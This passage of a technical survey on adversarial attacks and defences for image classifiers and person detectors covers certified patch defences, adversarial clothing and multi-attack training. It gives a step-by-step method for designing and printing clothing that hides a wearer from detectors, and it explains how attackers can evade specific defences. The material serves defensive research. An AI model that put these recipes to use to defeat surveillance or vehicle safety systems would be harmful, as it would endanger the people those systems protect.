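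The proof does not depend on the patch's content or how the attacker chose it. It also requires no assumptions about the classifier's internals, so the method is easy to adapt. For example, *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends it to classifiers that assign several labels to one image.

### The number of predictions

The defender chooses the number of mask positions along each side of the image, and the size of the masks follows. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k positions per side, the distance s between neighbouring masks (the stride) and the mask width m are

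s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the stride is ⌈193/6⌉ = 33 and the mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. Along each side, the masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. A mask that starts at pixel 33 covers every patch that starts between 33 and 65, and the next mask covers those that start at 66 or later. The last mask starts at 160 instead of 165 so that it ends at the edge of the image.

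Six positions in each direction give 36 masks. To certify an image, the defender needs correct predictions on the unpatched image for all 36 single masks and all 36 × 35/2 = 630 pairs. These 666 predictions guarantee the result for a patch at any of the 37,249 positions, whatever its content. Classifying an image without certifying it takes only 36 predictions when the first-round labels agree.

Each mask has four times the area of the patch, and two masks together can hide 16% of the image. Smaller masks would hide less, but the defender would need more of them. If the masks were no larger than the patch, the defender would need one at each of the 37,249 positions and almost 700 million predictions per image. With fewer than 36 masks, the defence is faster but certifies less. In *PatchCleanser*'s tests on 5,000 ImageNet images, the fast setting took 79 milliseconds per image and certified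 44.3%, while the setting with 36 masks took 672 milliseconds and certified 62.2%.

### Results on ImageNet

PatchCleanser was a large improvement on PatchGuard. It used a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, which was 84.8% accurate without the defence and 83.9% with it. It certified 62.1% of images in the full test set against a patch covering 2% of the image, so no attacker who respects that limit can push accuracy on the test set below 62.1%.

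Later papers changed different parts of the method. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) trained the classifier to cope better with masks. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply double masking to intermediate features as well as pixels, to make it more efficient. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the two rounds of masking with one, and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the certificate to images that may already contain a patch. The table gives results for a patch covering about 2% of the image. The score for improved training comes from the comparison in *CertMask*, and the PatchCURE score comes from the tests in *MRCert*.

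| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard (2020) | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser (2021) | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser with improved training (2023) | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| PatchCURE (2023) | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| CertMask (2025) | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| MRCert (2026) | 81.3% | 39.5% |

The proof behind CertMask's score, which looks like a major advance, has a gap. The method places the masks so that every possible patch lies under at least k of them, with k = 6 in the main tests. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the method returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one. Lyu and colleagues prove that the masks cover every patch, but not that this vote gives the right label. Suppose that six masks hide the patch and give the correct label, a seventh leaves part of the patch visible but still gives the correct label, and all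 the others give the same wrong label. The correct label then has seven votes instead of six, so the method returns the wrong one.

The scores also give reason for doubt. On a 3% patch, certified accuracy was highest, at 78.6%, with k = 1, when the correct label is guaranteed only one vote. The 75.5% is also close to the 74.3% that *PatchCleanser* reports for an older method that only detects patches, which is an easier task. A single round does not necessarily take less computation, either. By CertMask's formula, the setting in the table needs 1,176 masked images, compared with 666 for PatchCleanser. Excluding CertMask, the best certified accuracy in the table is 64.9%, less than three points above the result from 2021.

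### Warnings instead of labels

A detector keeps the classifier's ordinary label but adds a warning when there may be a patch. The simplest rule is to warn whenever a mask changes the label. If the classifier labels the unpatched image correctly under each mask alone, any patch that causes a wrong label will trigger a warning, because the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label. With 36 masks, this certificate needs 36 correct predictions instead of 666.

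Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, weaken the condition further. Their method, HiCert, also certifies images that the classifier mislabels under some masks, if its confidence in those wrong labels is low. To compensate, HiCert warns whenever the labels disagree or the confidence under any mask is low. A harmful patch then triggers a warning because the mask that hides it either restores the correct label, which disagrees with the wrong one, or produces a label with low confidence. Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, the gap between clean and certified accuracy was 0.1 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for the best earlier detector.

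This figure means little without the rate of false alarms. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that warned about every image would satisfy the definition, and they accept that HiCert may leave fewer images usable in exchange for safety. An attacker can also trigger warnings deliberately. At a staffed checkpoint, a warning prompts a guard to look, which is what the operator wants. A driverless car has no one to check the sign, so an attacker who can trigger a warning at every stop sign does damage through the warnings alone.

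### Certificates for images that may already contain a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate requires the correct label and the unpatched image, so it can be used to measure a success rate on a test set, but an operator cannot use it to decide whether to trust the label given to a new image. The operator could replace the correct label with the classifier's own answer and check that every pair of masks agrees with it. But this would leave the operator without a certificate when one is most needed. If the original image would have passed the check, a successfully patched version cannot, because the mask that hides the patch brings back the original label.

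MRCert solves this by using up to four masks at once:

1. If every pair of masks gives the same label as the whole image, return that label. Issue a certificate if every set of three masks gives it too.
2. Otherwise, look for a mask whose label stays the same when any two further masks are added. Such a mask has probably removed a patch, so return its label. Issue a certificate if the label also survives any three further masks.
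3. Otherwise, try to recover a label using pairs of masks, or return the classifier's original answer, but issue no certificate.

The additional masks allow for a second patch that the attacker might have added. The certificate guarantees that no single patch placed on the incoming image would change the defence's answer. If the incoming image already has one patch, the original image differs from it only in that region, so the guarantee covers the original too. The defence would therefore have given the same answer without the attack. That answer is still wrong if the defence would have misclassified the original.

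Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with real adversarial patches. Among the images that fooled the underlying classifier, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% with 16-pixel-wide patches and 24.8% with 32-pixel-wide patches. PatchCURE could certify none of them. Across all the images with 32-pixel patches, PatchCURE recovered more correct labels than MRCert (62.2% compared with 49.0%), but it gave the operator no way to tell which labels to trust.

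Providing certificates for attacked images lowers certified accuracy, since the classifier has to recognise objects behind more masks. At 32 pixels, MRCert's certified accuracy on unpatched images was 14 points below PatchCURE's. MRCert guaranteed a certificate for both the original and every patched version of only 15.6% of images, though this rose to 38.7% at 16 pixels. It therefore gives stronger assurance for fewer images, which suits an operator who has a fallback when there is no certificate.

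### Maximum size, shape and number

All these guarantees depend on a limit the defender sets in advance. A 32-pixel patch is one seventh as wide as a 224-pixel image. On a road sign 75 cm wide that fills the image, the guarantee covers one square sticker up to about 11 cm wide. The adversarial eyeglasses that cover 6% of a face image don't fit inside such a square, and neither do several stickers spread across a stop sign. The 62.1% figure therefore doesn't cover two of the best-known physical attacks.

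The guarantee doesn't hold if the patch is larger than the limit, but the defender can choose a higher limit. Doing so mainly reduces the number of images that can be certified. PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of ImageNet images against a patch 64 pixels wide and 20.5% against one 112 pixels wide. Its accuracy on unpatched images stayed above 80% even at 112 pixels.

As in rectangle training, the guarantee covers any shape that fits inside the square, but a long strip may not fit even if its area is small. *PatchCleanser* shows that six rectangular shapes, from 5 × 224 to 224 × 5 pixels, are enough to cover every rectangle with an area up to 1% of the image. On 500 test images, certified accuracy was 49.8% against all these rectangles and 68.2% against squares alone.

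Two separate patches are harder to defend against. The defence then needs two masks instead of one, and certification has to consider up to four at once. With 36 masks, certification takes 66,711 predictions instead of 666. Certified accuracy on the same 500 images was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%. In their tests for MRCert, Zhou and colleagues found that PatchCURE could not certify any 224-pixel image against two patches of 48 pixels or more. An attacker who has printed one sticker can easily print another, so the limit of one patch is harder to justify than the limit on size.

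The proof assumes that pixels outside the patch stay the same, but a real sticker can change those too. For example, a bright sticker may cause a camera with automatic exposure to darken the rest of the picture. Slightly larger masks would deal with a blurred edge around the sticker, but not with a change that affects every pixel.

### Patches and masks that hide the object

A certificate is impossible if the masks hide what distinguishes one class from another. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested this on German road signs with 36 masks and patches covering 2.4% of the image. Without the PatchCleanser defence, two networks with ordinary training correctly classified 97.9% and 99.2% of 2,000 unaltered signs. With it, they certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the signs.

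The masks in the middle of the sign caused the failure. On the smaller network, a mask at the border lowered accuracy by about 3%, but each of the four central masks raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs received a certificate, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, while the defended networks' accuracy on unaltered signs fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Under actual digital attacks, adding PatchCleanser to the larger network lowered accuracy on patched signs from 76.6% to 74.6% with ordinary training, but raised it from 80.7% to 85.7% with the new training. The attacker designed these patches against the undefended networks, so a stronger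 attacker could reduce accuracy further, though not below the certified accuracy.

PatchCleanser's proof is thus valid for any classifier, but the number of images it can certify depends heavily on the classifier and the task. The object in an ImageNet photograph usually remains recognisable when part of it is hidden, whereas a single digit may be all that distinguishes one speed-limit sign from another.

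A patch can be large enough to change the meaning of a sign. If a small sticker turns the 3 on a 30 sign into an 8, drivers will also read the sign as 80. A road authority may still want a guarantee that the label stays at 30, since the sticker is vandalism, but the classifier would then have to output a different speed limit from the one people see. Norm balls that are too large cause the same conflict, so the defender has to limit patch size for the same reason as ε.

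### Coverage compared with a norm ball

A patch certificate and an l2 certificate from randomized smoothing cover very different changes. A 32-by-32-pixel color patch alters 3,072 values. If each value shifts by 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, the l2 size of the change is about 28. Smoothing certified few ImageNet images at a radius of 3, so its certificates are far too small to cover such a patch.

The patch certificate, in turn, doesn't cover some changes that are tiny in l2. If an attacker changes one pixel in each of two opposite corners by a single brightness level, the l2 size of the change is at most 0.01. But no 32-pixel square contains both pixels, so the certificate doesn't apply. It also doesn't cover a faint film over the lens.

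The patch certificate is therefore far more useful than the l2 certificate against an attacker who can add one small sticker to a scene. If the attacker instead uploads an image file and wants the change to go unnoticed, the l2 certificate covers more of the likely attacks.

Patch certificates also require less computation and are more certain. PatchCleanser makes 666 predictions per image, far fewer than smoothing requires, and its proof leaves no chance of error. But smoothing, unlike PatchCleanser, can certify an incoming image without knowing the correct label, even if an attacker has already altered the image. If the original lies within the certified radius of the altered image, both must get the same label. MRCert provides the same kind of assurance for patches, but only by adding more masks.

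A classifier with both l2 and patch certificates still has no guarantee against a sticker combined with faint noise across the rest of the image. The combined change is too large for the l2 ball and covers too much of the image for the patch set.

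## Attacks that cover more than a small patch

Rectangle training and patch certificates both assume that the attacker controls only a small part of the image. Patterned clothing is a good test of that assumption. Attackers usually use it against a person detector, a model that draws a box around each person in an image and gives each box a confidence score. The attack succeeds if the detector draws no box around the wearer.

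Researchers score detectors by average precision (AP), which runs from 0% to 100%. AP is high when the detector finds nearly everyone in a set of pictures and gives correct detections higher confidence scores than false alarms.

### The effect of patch size

In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first tested how well one defence, feature norm clipping (FNC), works as the patch grows. FNC caps the strength of a network's internal features because adversarial patches tend to produce unusually strong ones. Its design does not depend on the size of the patch.

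The attacker placed a square patch on each person, with sides 20% as long as the diagonal of the person's bounding box. The patch covers 10% of a box that is twice as tall as it is wide. Under this attack, Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, had an AP of 37.3% without a defence and at least 53.0% with FNC, even when the attacker designed the patch against FNC.

The researchers then made the patch's sides 1.5 times as long, so that it would cover 22.5% of the same box. The pattern still had 300 × 300 pixels, so the attacker had the same number of values to choose. At this size, FNC no longer gave any significant advantage against an adaptive attacker. But its AP stayed above 60% against patches designed for the undefended detector, so a non-adaptive test would have missed the failure.

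Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, provide separate evidence on the effect of area. They tested five published patterns, each in its original form and then repeated across all of a person's clothing, using simulated images and an undefended detector. An early patch hid the person in 12.6% of images in its original form, about as often as random camouflage (12.8%), and in 62.1% when repeated across the clothing. The most effective of the five went from 72.5% to 97.2%.

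### Designing and making the clothes

Few people could carry a huge board past a camera unnoticed, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues turned to clothes. They produced them as follows:

1. Take a 3D computer model of a person and treat every pixel of the pattern on its shirt and trousers as adjustable.
2. Render the model from different angles and paste it into one of 376 background photographs.
3. Run the detector and use its gradients to change the pattern so that the detector becomes less likely to find the person.
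4. Repeat this for 100 passes through the data. Penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and shift the pattern at random by up to 10% of its size, since clothes fit each body differently.
5. Print the pattern on fabric and tailor it into a shirt and a pair of trousers.

They tested nine defences. Five search the picture for suspicious regions and mask or weaken them. FNC and one other method clip internal features, and another adds a trained frame around the picture. The ninth is l∞ adversarial training with a bound of 4 levels. For this they used detectors from *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023).

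In simulation, the undefended Faster R-CNN had an AP of 88.52% on people in randomly patterned clothes and 0.03% on people in adversarial ones. The l∞-trained detector's AP fell from 93.72% to 5.97% when the attacker designed the pattern against it, which was still the best result of the nine defences. The pattern designed for the undefended detector was enough to reduce the AP of seven defences to 5.32% or less.

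### One outfit against nine defences

For the physical test, the researchers made four outfits. They designed three against one detector each and the fourth against three detectors jointly: the undefended one, the l∞-trained one and the one with FNC. Two people, 178 and 188 cm tall, wore the clothes and turned in circles in front of a camera. The attack succeeded in a frame if the detector produced no box with a confidence above 50% that matched the person's true position. A box matched if the area it shared with the person's true box was more than half of the two boxes' combined area.

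The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded.

| Detector | Clothes designed against the undefended detector | Clothes designed against the l∞-trained detector | Clothes designed against three detectors jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| l∞ training | 5.5% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| FNC | 95.3% | 46.9% | 98.4% |
| Best of the five image filters | 25.0% | 50.8% | 69.5% |
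| Two filters trained to find patches | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |

The jointly designed outfit succeeded in at least 64.8% of frames against every defence, including seven that the researchers had not used to design it. The two filters trained to find patches made no difference, presumably because they did not detect the outfit as a patch.

Clothes designed for an ordinary detector failed against the l∞-trained detector in about 19 frames out of 20, but clothes designed for the l∞-trained detector succeeded in about three frames out of four. Norm-bounded training therefore protects well against someone who copies a published pattern, but poorly against someone with access to the trained detector.

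These rates are for single frames, but an intruder must stay hidden for as long as the camera is watching. If a system raises an alarm after one detection in five independent frames, the jointly designed outfit would hide its wearer from the undefended detector 82% of the time and from the l∞-trained one 11% of the time. Real frames are not independent, however. The outfit succeeded in more than 80% of front views against every defence, so someone walking straight towards the camera would stay hidden from the l∞-trained detector more than 11% of the time. The attack was weakest from the side, where less of the pattern faces the camera.

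The researchers did not try to make the clothes look natural, so a guard might notice them. This is a weak safeguard, because Wang, Long and colleagues made clothes that resemble ordinary camouflage and still hid the wearer in over 90% of images at most viewing angles, though they did not test any defences. Adding a thermal camera may not be enough either. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothes designed to fool detectors that combine visible and thermal images. These clothes succeeded at least 70% of the time against each of eight defences, including adversarial training.

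### Training on larger patches

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained Faster R-CNN on larger patches and found that it did not help. When they doubled the side length of the training patch, AP under one clothing attack fell from 50.8% to 24.6%. They suspect that a large patch destroys so much of the object that the model can no longer learn from the image, which is also a problem with large norm balls.

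They had more success when they trained with both patches and l∞ noise of up to 4 levels across the whole image. They tested a patch and two kinds of clothing, one with a repeating pattern and one limited to camouflage colours and shapes. All the attacks in the table are simulated and adaptive, and the figures are average precision (AP).

| Training | Patch | Repeating pattern | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
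| Ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| l∞ noise only (Li, Chen and Hu) | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Square patches and l∞ noise | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Selected parts of patches and l∞ noise | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Training on patches alone gave almost no protection against adversarial clothing, while training on l∞ noise alone gave substantial protection. Adding square patches to the noise made the detector worse against clothing than noise alone. Combining them helped only when Li, Zhu and colleagues divided each patch into 64 small squares and kept the half where the loss was most sensitive to changes. Ten defences designed for patches reached at most 6.0% AP against either kind of clothing, far less than l∞ training, although two of them did better than l∞ training against the patch.

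Training with l∞-bounded noise was useful as part of the full method on all three detectors, but it was unreliable on its own. On DN-DETR, which has a different architecture, l∞ training alone left AP at 0.0% and 0.1% against the two kinds of clothing, while the full method reached 16.8% and 56.8%. On the third detector, FCOS, l∞ training lowered AP under the patch from 53.9% to 29.9%.

### Masking strong patterns

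Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, kept the l∞-trained detector and put a filter in front of it. Their Adversarial Spectrum Defense relies on the observation that adversarial patches and clothes have stronger contrast than ordinary parts of a photograph, at several scales. It measures contrast with a wavelet transform, which splits an image into details of different sizes while recording where each detail is. The defence works as follows:

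1. Convert the picture to grey, with brightness from 0 to 1, and divide it into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels.
2. In each block, let a and b be the brightness values in the top row and c and d those in the bottom row. Compute the left-right difference ½(b + d − a − c), the up-down difference ½(c + d − a − b) and the diagonal difference ½(a + d − b − c).
3. Take the square root of the sum of their squares and average the result over neighbouring blocks. Mark places where it exceeds 0.17.
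4. Replace each block with the single value ½(a + b + c + d) and repeat the process on this coarser picture. Double the threshold each time, because these values are on average twice as large.
5. Blur every marked region and run the l∞-trained detector on the result.

The defence does this with zero, one, two and three levels of detail and merges the boxes from all four runs. This raises the time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds.

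Suppose the left half of a block has a brightness of 0.2 and the right half 0.8. The difference is 0.6, so the defence blurs a region filled with such blocks. If the values are 0.45 and 0.55 instead, the difference is only 0.1 and the defence does not blur the region. An attacker who knows the threshold can therefore avoid the blurring by keeping all the pattern's values within 0.17 of each other.

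A faint pattern of this kind resembles a norm-bounded attack because it consists of small variations spread over many pixels. It stays within about 22 levels of mid-grey, which is more than the detector's training bound but far less than the contrast of a typical patch. An l∞-trained detector should resist it better than an ordinary one. The training also helps the filter, because an attacker needs a bolder pattern to fool an l∞-trained detector, and the filter can find bold patterns more easily. The researchers measured higher contrast at every scale in patches and clothing patterns designed against such a detector than in ordinary image regions.

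The mathematical argument for this division of labour has a gap. Zhang, Chang and colleagues prove that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the wavelet values of the change at level i are at most 2ⁱε. They then rely on the false converse, that small wavelet values mean small pixel changes. If a plain black shirt becomes plain white, every pixel in it changes by 1, but the differences between its pixels stay at 0. Converting the picture to grey creates another gap, because a red and green pattern whose colours have the same grey value also produces no differences. The filter therefore lets through large smooth changes and some large colour changes, and l∞ training may not protect against those.

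### What each component contributes

The researchers tested the filter and the training separately and together. These tests are the most direct evidence on whether norm-bounded robustness is useful as a component of a defense. The table gives the AP of Faster R-CNN under the strongest adaptive attack they tried in simulation.

| Attack | Neither | Filter only | l∞ training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
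| Flat patch | 37.0% | 58.8% | 55.5% | 88.0% |
| Patch on a T-shirt | 8.9% | 60.2% | 9.6% | 62.0% |
| Clothes, repeating pattern | 0.2% | 15.9% | 29.1% | 70.1% |
| Clothes, camouflage | 0.3% | 4.7% | 39.6% | 54.6% |

Adding l∞ training to the filter raised AP by 29 points against the flat patch, 54 against the repeating pattern and 50 against the camouflage. In all three cases, the combination raised AP by more than the sum of the two defenses' separate gains. But the training added less than 2 points against the T-shirt patch. The area covered does not explain this difference, because the full sets of clothes cover even more of the body.

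The attacker tried three strategies with the flat patch: following the gradients of the whole defence, adding a penalty for high wavelet values, and restricting the pattern to a brightness range of 0.17. Against the filter alone, the restricted pattern did the most damage, lowering AP to 58.8%, compared with about 72% for the other two. Once the detector also had l∞ training, the restricted pattern was the least effective of the three, with AP at 92.7%. This fits the proposed explanation that norm-bounded training deals with the faint patterns that the filter misses.

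The most effective attack on the combination, the one with the penalty, left AP at 88.0%. In principle it could have found smooth or equal-grey patterns, so the gap in the proof may matter less in practice, at least for patches. But the experiments never replaced l∞ training with another kind of robust training, such as the one from *PBCAT*, which might have worked better behind the filter. The results therefore show that the filter needs a robust detector behind it, but not that training against a norm ball is the best way to get one.

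The filter's advantage also varied between detectors. On YOLOv8, the filter with l∞ training averaged 57.8% over the four attacks, while an older filter with the same training averaged 53.1% but did better against camouflage.

The physical evidence is much weaker. Zhang, Chang and colleagues tested each kind of clothing on 192 video frames of three people indoors and three outdoors. With the filter alone, AP was 85.9% for the repeating pattern and 19.0% for camouflage. With l∞ training alone, it was 99.0% and 100%, and with the two combined, it was 100% for each. Because training alone was already almost perfect, the videos are little help in judging what the filter adds. The clothes were also an easy test because they were designed to fool an undefended detector. In the earlier experiment, such clothes fooled an l∞-trained detector in only 5.5% of frames, compared with 76.6% for adaptive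 ones.

The defence has not been tested against the strongest simulated clothing attack either. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used an unconstrained attack, in which every pixel of the pattern could vary freely. It reduced the l∞-trained Faster R-CNN to an AP of 5.97%, far below its scores against the repeating and camouflage patterns. Zhang, Chang and colleagues wrote a year later that no unconstrained clothing attack exists. The combined defence might lose much of its advantage against one.

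Only its designers have tested the combined defence. They belong to the Tsinghua University research group that also produced the clothing attack, *PBCAT* and the l∞-trained detectors. The group has a good record of attacking its own work, but independent researchers have often broken defences that survived their designers' adaptive tests. According to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, defences that rely on properties common to all patches are relatively robust to adaptive attacks. High contrast may be such a property. Clothes with gradual shading, or with colours that become the same grey in greyscale, would be a good test of that.

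### Patches in noisy pictures

An attack can also cover more than a small patch without extra effort from the attacker, because cameras add noise to the whole picture. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) combined ten published patches with random noise and tested them on ten image classifiers. The patches alone lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 82.7% to 60.9%, and adding Gaussian noise lowered it to 19.7%. A vision transformer was more accurate, at 82.7% with the patches alone and 68.2% with noise added.

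Kumar and Agarwal do not report accuracy under noise alone, so part of this drop may be unrelated to the patches. Their attack success rates are more informative because they appear to count only predictions of the label the attacker wanted, since they are much lower than the error rates. On ResNet-50, success rose from 7.0% with patches alone to 27.7% with both patches and Gaussian noise. Random noise alone is unlikely to favour the attacker's label, so it probably made the patches more effective.

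Neither a patch certificate nor a small norm ball covers this combination. Norm-bounded training might help with the faint part, as it seems to do behind the wavelet filter, but Kumar and Agarwal did not test any norm-trained classifiers.

They tested whether a separate model could recognise pictures that contain a patch. The best model was about 99% accurate when the test pictures contained the patch it had trained on. On patches not in the training data, the highest average accuracy was 77% to 80%, and noise reduced it by another 5 to 6 points.

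## Training against a list of attacks

The most robust person detector in the *PBCAT* experiments was trained on patches and l∞ noise together. A defender can extend this idea to any number of attacks by defining a perturbation set for each, S₁ to Sₙ, and training the model to withstand them all. The norm ball is then one of these sets, and no single set has to describe every physical attack.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define two scores for such a model. The average error rate is the mean of its error rates under the n attacks. The union error rate assumes that the attacker picks the most damaging attack for each image:

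R_union = E [ max over k and δ ∈ Sₖ of 1(f(x + δ) ≠ y) ]

Here f is the classifier, and 1(·) equals 1 when the classifier errs and 0 otherwise. For attacks such as rotations, x + δ stands for the rotated image. Union accuracy is 1 − R_union, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every attack on the list. Tramèr and Boneh consider the union more natural for security because an attacker can choose which attack to use.

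### From separate scores to union accuracy

Suppose a model classifies 80% of images correctly under each of three attacks, so each attack defeats 20%. If all three defeat the same images, union accuracy is 80%. If they defeat entirely different images, 60% of the images fall to some attack and union accuracy is only 40%. If the failures are independent, it is about 51%. For separate accuracies a₁ to aₙ, the limits are

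max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − aₖ)) ≤ union accuracy ≤ min aₖ

With five attacks at 80% each, union accuracy could be zero.

On short lists of lp attacks, a model's union accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under every attack, tends to be close to its lowest accuracy under any single attack. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained a CIFAR-10 model that was 48.0% accurate under l∞ attacks, 64.3% under l2 attacks and 53.0% under l1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. If failures under the three attacks had been independent, union accuracy would have been about 16%, but it was 47.0%. Tramèr and Boneh found the same pattern in their models, where most images withstood either every attack or none.

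A model is less likely to withstand every attack on a list when the list is longer and more varied. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) tested one CIFAR-10 model against 12 types of attack, most of which it had not trained on. Its lowest accuracy under any one type was 22.57%, but its union accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly under all 12, was 6.23%.

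Published "union" scores are not always comparable. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" to mean the average of the l∞ and l2 accuracies. A model with accuracies of 45% and 65% would score 55% by that definition, although its true union accuracy cannot exceed 45%.

### Three training objectives

Let Aₖ(x) be the altered image that attack k finds for x. Tramèr and Boneh propose two objectives, one for each of their scores:

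- **MAX:** min over θ of E [ maxₖ L(θ, Aₖ(x), y) ]
- **AVG:** min over θ of E [ (1/n) Σₖ L(θ, Aₖ(x), y) ]

MAX trains on only the most damaging of the n altered images, while AVG trains on all of them. AVG can therefore leave a model seriously weak against one attack in return for small gains against others. If one model has losses of 1, 1 and 1 under three attacks and another has 0.1, 0.1 and 2.5, the second is better under AVG because its average loss is lower (0.9 compared with 1). The first is better under MAX because its highest loss is lower (1 compared with 2.5).

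Both objectives run each attack separately. Maini and colleagues instead build a single perturbation that can switch between norms at every step, a method they call multi steepest descent (MSD):

1. Start with δ = 0 and compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
2. For each norm p, find the step vₚ that raises the loss fastest for its size. The l∞ and l2 steps are the same as in ordinary PGD, while the l1 step changes only the values with the largest gradients.
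3. Project each result back into its own ball: δₚ = Projₚ(δ + vₚ).
4. Keep the δₚ with the highest loss as the new δ, and repeat.

MSD works when every attack on the list can take a gradient step from the same altered image. A rotation can't easily do this, so MSD is harder to use on a list that mixes noise with changes of viewpoint.

The table shows Maini and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, with bounds of 0.03 in l∞, 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1.

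| Training | Unaltered | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| l2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| l1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| MAX | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| AVG | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

MAX does worse than AVG on the union, even though it is meant to optimise for the union. MAX would be the right objective if every attack found its true worst case, but training uses approximate attacks, and a model can learn to make their search fail without becoming robust. The l1-only model was 69.1% accurate under the gradient attack used in its training, but only 8.4% accurate under an l1 attack that uses no gradients.

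Tramèr and Boneh traced this problem on MNIST to the network's first layer. Models trained against l∞ noise learn filters that output zero for any pixel below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and l∞ noise cannot raise them above the threshold. An l1 or l2 attack can, because it may change a few pixels a lot, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so it doesn't help a gradient-based search find which pixels to change. Their models trained on all three norms learned the same thresholding, so they seemed robust to l1 and l2 attacks until the researchers tried attacks that don't use gradients.

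MSD was less prone to this failure on MNIST. Maini and colleagues found that only 10% of the settings they tried for MAX gave a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the settings for MSD gave one above 50%. Their best MSD model reached 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for MAX and 34.9% for AVG.

### Whether robustness to one attack excludes robustness to another

A perfect search would still not help if the attacks on the list demanded contradictory things of the model. Tramèr and Boneh prove that this can happen, using an artificial task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature and d faint ones:

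- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise.
- Each faint feature x₁, …, x_d follows a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

If d = 10,000, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.95, then η = 0.02. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. One that adds up the faint features is right about 98% of the time, because their sum has a mean of ±200 and a standard deviation of 100.

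An l∞ attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η = 0.04 hardly affects the strong feature, but can move the mean of the sum from 200 to −200, so the classifier that uses the sum is right only about 2% of the time. An l1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can hardly affect the sum, but can turn the strong feature from 1 into −1, so the classifier that uses the strong feature fails.

No classifier can avoid this. Suppose the l∞ attacker takes an input from class +1 and shifts its faint features to look like those of class −1, while the l1 attacker takes an input from class −1 and flips its strong feature to look like that of class +1. Both attackers produce inputs with the same distribution, so whichever label the classifier gives is wrong for one of the two classes. The same holds with the classes swapped. The error rates under the two attacks therefore average at least 50%, which a classifier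 can match by always giving the same label.

A second theorem gives nearly the same result for l∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts. The features now form a grid, and the spatial attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions. The average error rate is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks as 1/√N.

The proof requires that each attacker can completely overturn one kind of evidence and that no other evidence exists. A real stop sign has a shape, a colour and letters, and an attacker who spoils one of these may leave the others intact. Tramèr and Boneh caution that the distributions in the proof are much simpler than real data, so they also measured the trade-off on images. They compared a general model trained on several attacks with specialised models trained on one attack each. If there were no trade-off, the general model's union accuracy could equal the lowest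 accuracy that any specialist achieves on its own attack.

| Images and attacks | Possible without a trade-off | MAX | MSD (Maini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l∞, l2 and l1 | 71.8% | 52.4% | 65.2% |
| MNIST, l∞ and rotation with shift | 91.4% | 83.8% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ and l1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 63.2% |

The MSD scores come from Maini and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the original tests. About two thirds of the largest gap seems to have come from a failure of training, since a better search closed that much of it. The remaining drop on CIFAR-10 is about three percentage points, far too small to suggest that robustness to one type of attack rules out robustness to another. In Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the models trained with AVG and MSD even resisted l2 attacks better than the model trained only on l2 attacks.

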